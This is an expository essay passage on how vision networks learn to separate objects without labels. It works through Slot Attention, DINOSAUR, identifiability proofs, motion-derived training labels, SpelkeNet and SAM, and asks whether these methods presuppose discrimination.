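Suppose half the locations in a picture show a brown dog, with features (1, 0), and the other half a white dog, with features (0, 1). Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the sums simple, let the score be five times the dot product, and let each slot become its weighted average of the features. At a brown location, A scores 3 and B scores 2, which gives A a share of 0.73. A then moves to (0.73, 0.27), and its share of the brown dog rises to 0.91 in the second round and 0.98 in the third.

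If both slots had started at (0.5, 0.5), every share would have stayed at one half. The random start makes the slots differ, and the competition enlarges the difference. Neither determines in advance that the slots will divide the picture by dog.

Locatello and colleagues tested Slot Attention on artificial scenes with a score that compares the network's grouping of pixels with the true one, where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The method scored 98.8 on scenes of simple solids and 91.3 on scenes of flat coloured shapes. When ordinary layers produced the slots instead, the scores were about 60, so the mechanism mattered. But the score leaves out background pixels, so it doesn't measure whether the network can separate an object from what is behind it.

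The network was not given the location of any object, but its designers did supply the number of slots, the competition between them, and a decoder that draws each slot separately. *Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (2026) shows that the procedure, viewed as clustering, maximises a bound on the probability of the data. This helps to explain why the procedure works, but even a good cluster may not correspond to an object.

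### Why did slots fail on photographs?

Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, trained more than 200 models from scratch, using Slot Attention and three similar methods. The methods did very well on simple artificial scenes but failed on real photographs. They measured what made the photographs harder, such as how much the colour varies within an object, how irregular its outline is, and how closely it resembles the background. A chair with a colourful pattern in a cluttered room, for example, is harder to pick out than a ball of one colour on a clean background. Yang and Yang concluded that the assumptions built into these methods don't fit real objects.

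A likely reason is that reconstructing pixels favours groups of pixels that a short list of numbers can describe, such as an evenly coloured wall but not a patterned chair.

Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, found that using the wrong number of slots, especially during training, also makes the network split or merge objects. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024) adjusts the number to each picture, but in one photograph it still separated a T-shirt from the wearer's head. This counts as a mistake because the annotations don't divide the person there, though the division seems reasonable, since a T-shirt can be taken off.

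Slots began to work on photographs when researchers changed what the slots had to reconstruct. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which reconstructs the features of a network already trained by self-supervision. Two patches of a patterned chair may have quite different colours but similar features, so one slot can more easily describe both. The paper describes DINOSAUR as the first unsupervised slot method to scale to everyday photographs.

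So the network's features probably contained part of the division before the slots were applied. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) says it uses DINOv2 because the network's features already correspond well to object boundaries. In *MUFASA*, Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) improved the division by using features from several layers instead of only the last. This fits the evidence that the same-object signal is often strongest before the last layer.

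Pretrained features may not be essential, though. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) trains the slots and the features together, from scratch, on up to about 241,000 everyday photographs. The slots reconstruct features from a teacher derived from the model itself, as in BYOL. The trained model performed comparably to slot models that use DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. A network can therefore learn suitable features without a pretrained encoder, although the slots are still built in.

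### When must a slot contain exactly one object?

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which a network is guaranteed to recover the true objects without labels. They model each object in a scene as a short list of numbers for properties such as position and colour, and suppose that an unknown process turns all the lists into a picture. They make two main assumptions about this process.

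The first is compositionality: each pixel depends on at most one object. The second is irreducibility, which means that nobody can divide an object's pixels into two parts that vary independently. To test this, we count the independent ways in which a set of pixels can change, which is the rank of a matrix of derivatives. Two parts S₁ and S₂ belong together if

rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂)

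Suppose a ball is described by two numbers for position and one for colour. Its upper half can change in three ways, and so can its lower half. The whole ball can change in only three ways, which is fewer than 3 + 3, so the halves are parts of one object. Two separate balls can change in six ways, which equals 3 + 3, so they are two objects.

By this test, a dog and its collar are one object if they always move together. The dog's pixels depend on its two position coordinates and its coat colour, and the collar's pixels depend on the same two coordinates and the collar's colour. Together they can change in four ways, whereas they could change in six if they moved independently. The shared position is enough to make them one object, even though their colours are unrelated.

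Brady and colleagues then prove that a network recovers the objects if it meets three conditions. It must reconstruct every picture exactly, its own decoder must be compositional, and its slots must contain no more numbers than the scene requires. Each slot then contains everything about one object and nothing about the others, although the slots may come in any order and each may encode its object's properties in its own way.

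Suppose the network draws the two balls using two slots of three numbers each, and one slot draws the upper halves of both balls. Those halves can change in six ways, but the slot has only three numbers, so the missing information would have to come from the other slot. Some pixels would then depend on two slots, which compositionality rules out.

The proof makes no assumption about which objects tend to appear together. Brady and colleagues reject definitions of an object that rely on statistical dependence, because a coffee cup makes a table more likely even though the two are separate. This is the old difficulty about food and forks, which they answer differently from Mill. For them, a ball is one object because its parts share information within a single scene, however rarely balls appear.

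One measure of how far a decoder is from being compositional is the sum, over all pixels and pairs of slots, of the product of the two slots' effects on the pixel. The sum is zero only if no pixel depends on more than one slot. Of 180 models trained on artificial data with two, three or five objects, those with a low sum and a low reconstruction error recovered the objects, as the theory predicts.

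Slot Attention and two other existing methods showed the same tendency on pictures of two to four simple shapes. But their slots also contained some information about other objects. The theorem doesn't rule this out when slots are larger than an object requires, and these models used slots of 16 numbers for objects with only five properties.

Real scenes also break the assumptions. A pixel in a reflection depends on two objects, and so may a pixel on the border where the white dog covers part of the brown one. The theorem also applies only to networks that meet its conditions, and doesn't show that training will produce one. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) adds conditions under which such a network can also handle new combinations of familiar objects, again with tests on artificial pictures.

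The most interesting part of the proof for the old dispute is that it needs both compositionality, to separate objects from one another, and irreducibility, to keep each object whole. Without irreducibility, one slot could contain two unrelated things and still satisfy compositionality.

### Can motion supply the division?

Motion helped infants see the partly hidden rod as one object, and *Self-supervised Object-Centric Learning for Videos* (2023) notes that motion is particularly useful for separating several objects of the same kind. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used motion to train a network that afterwards needs only a single image.

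Their labels come from optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. A program forms a group by starting at one pixel and adding each neighbouring pixel whose flow differs from its own by at most 1.5. It repeats this from each added pixel until it can add no more. It discards groups of fewer than 100 pixels and treats the largest group as background.

The loss compares pairs of pixels from the same image. If *d* is the distance between their embeddings, then

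- for two pixels in the same moving group, loss = d²
- for two pixels in different groups, loss = max(1 − d, 0)²
- for two background pixels, loss = 0.

At a distance of 0.6, for example, a pair from one group adds 0.36 to the loss and a pair from different groups adds 0.16. The first pair moves closer together, and the second moves apart until its distance reaches 1. The loss excludes pairs of background pixels because the background may contain objects that the program missed.

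This works even if an object is still, because when the camera moves sideways, near things shift more than distant ones. Suppose a point shifts by 100 pixels divided by its distance in metres. A parked car 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels and a wall 20 metres away by 5, so the program separates them. Things at 50 and 100 metres shift by 2 pixels and 1 pixel. That difference is below the threshold, so they become one group if they touch in the image. A road can also form a single group, even though its near end shifts much more than its far end, because the flow changes only slightly from one pixel to the next.

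The first round produced labels for 195 million frames from 7,163 hours of video, about two-thirds of it driving footage. In a second round, the trained network proposed more masks. The program adjusted these and kept only those with flow edges covering at least 40% of the boundary and at most 5% of the interior. This raised the total to 421 million labeled frames from the same videos.

Li and colleagues tested the network on tasks from driving. The table compares it with DINOv3 and with a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Lower is better for depth error, and higher is better for the other two measures.

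| Task | Network size | Trained on motion | DINOv3 | ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth error | Small | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Depth error | Large | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Finding objects in 3D | Small | 50.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| Finding objects in 3D | Large | 52.9 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| Mapping occupied space | Small | 38.5 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| Mapping occupied space | Large | 40.0 | 41.0 | 37.6 |

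The comparison with ImageNet labels is fairer than the one with DINOv3, which has a different architecture. Motion gave better results than the labels on all three tasks. The second round helped only a little. For example, it raised the largest network's score for finding objects in 3D from 56.80 to 56.92.

None of these tasks directly measures whether the network separates two dogs. The evidence for that is a set of example pictures in which the pixels most similar to a chosen point mostly lie on the same object. Li and colleagues compared their labels with masks from SAM 2, a segmentation model, on 200 frames. The first-round labels covered only 13.8% of the area that SAM 2 assigned to objects, but where a label matched a mask, the two overlapped by 83.8%. The program therefore finds few objects but outlines them fairly well. This comparison doesn't test what the network learned from the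 labels.

The network also had a good deal of help. The flow estimator was already trained, and the claim that the method needs no human annotation applies only to the videos. If the estimator learned from artificial scenes with known motion, as many do, whoever made those scenes had already divided them into moving things. The threshold sets how different two motions must be to be separated, so two dogs walking side by side at the same speed may come out as one. The background rule separates figure from ground before the network receives any labels. The program also discards any frame whose largest group doesn't stretch across the picture.

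The network does learn to separate objects in a still picture, without relying on motion. It does this by learning which colours, textures and edges usually go with a group that moves together, which is an association between appearance and motion.

In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) rely more on learning. They trained a network, SpelkeNet, on internet videos to predict how a scene might move. They then gave it a still picture, specified that one point moves in a certain direction, and recorded which other pixels it predicted would move the same way. They repeated this virtual poke in several directions, averaged the results, and used a standard thresholding method to isolate the object.

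Averaging matters because a poke can have more than one outcome. If somebody pulls a person's hand, either the hand moves alone or the whole person moves with it. A plate and the food on it also move together, so common motion makes them one object while the food is on the plate.

### Do segmentation models make slots unnecessary?

A segmentation model learns from pictures in which the objects already have masks. The best known is SAM, which learned from over a billion masks, according to *Segmentation of Moving Objects During Camera Motion Using the OWL Function* (2026). Li and colleagues describe a loop in which a model helped annotators make masks for this collection, so they didn't have to draw each one from scratch.

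In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that such models can largely do what slots were meant to do. They compared SAM and a smaller model, HQES, with recent slot methods on artificial scenes of 11 to 23 realistic objects. HQES scored 87.2 for grouping pixels, while the best slot methods scored 71.1. The gap was wider for how closely the masks fit the objects, where HQES scored 63.8 and the best slot method scored 29.9. HQES had trained on only about 151,000 images, none of them scenes of this kind.

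Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to recognise objects in misleading surroundings. They cut out each object, placed it on a grey background and gave it to a classifier. On photographs of birds with unsuitable backgrounds, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 83.6% to 96.0% with HQES's masks and to 92.1% with masks from slots. But in both cases they used the correct answer to choose which mask to classify. When they instead chose by how certain several classifiers were, accuracy with HQES's masks reached only 86.8%. They acknowledge that picking out the relevant object is still a problem.

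Rubinstein and colleagues make a strong case if the aim is to get good masks. But their case doesn't explain how a learner could come to divide scenes without masks, and they list how infants do this among the open questions. In response to the objection that their method isn't unsupervised, they ask why it should be, since infants also receive more than still images.

Some on the other side answer that segmentation models learn the wrong division. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that SAM often gives separate masks to logos on bottles, shadows and camera lenses, none of which normally moves by itself. They report that SpelkeNet finds movable objects better than SAM on 500 photographs. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) makes the same complaint about texture and reports a similar advantage over SAM 2, even when nobody indicates where the objects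 are. However, Venkatesh and colleagues chose the test photographs to fit their definition of an object and removed things that don't move, such as kitchen sinks, so SAM may have done worse partly because it was built for a different task.

SAM also normally needs a prompt, such as a point on the object. *Segmentation of Moving Objects During Camera Motion Using the OWL Function* suggests that groups of pixels with common motion could provide the prompts, and that SAM's masks could then refine those groups. *Slot-RAE* (2026) defends slots for a different use, composing new pictures from separate objects. Finding the objects is only the first step in this, and the paper doesn't aim to do it better than every rival method.

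### Is discrimination presupposed?

Each method contains a separating step, but the steps come from different places.

| Method | Separating step | Given | Learned | Taken from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Competition between slots | Number of slots, competition, separate drawing of each slot | Which parts of a picture share a slot | Nothing |
| DINOSAUR | The same competition, applied to pretrained features | The slots | The features, in earlier training, and how to group them | Nothing directly |
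| Object Concepts Emerge from Motion | A threshold on differences in flow, then a loss that pushes groups apart | Flow estimator, threshold, background rule | How to find similar groups in a still image | Nothing for the videos |
| SpelkeNet | A threshold on predicted common motion | The poking procedure | What is likely to move together | Nothing in training; the test masks |
| SAM and HQES | Fitting masks that already separate objects | Masks as the form of the answer | How to divide new pictures | Where one object ends and another begins |

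The argument that discrimination comes first is strongest for SAM and HQES. Like a network trained on the label "dog", they inherit distinctions that people had already made.

The case that the division is supplied is weaker for Slot Attention. The designers decided that the network would divide every picture into a few parts, but not where the divisions would fall. The softmax over slots is built in, not learned by comparing things such as a red ball and a white one. Like the distinct nerves in James's examples, it makes separation easier without being discrimination in his sense. A threshold on optical flow is also a fixed rule that works before any learning and doesn't improve.

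So these methods presuppose separation, but they mostly don't require the network to have learned discrimination. The separation also doesn't have to take the form of slots or masks, since DINOv2 developed its same-object signal without either.

The choice of separating step also affects what counts as an object. If the brown dog always wears its red collar, a method based on motion will tend to group the two together. SAM may return the collar alone if the prompt is a point on it. An annotator who has to outline every dog will probably include the collar in the dog's outline, while one who has to outline clothing will separate them. A slot-based model might do either, depending on how many slots it has. A network can learn to apply any of these divisions to new scenes, but in each case something outside its learning has helped to determine which division it learns.
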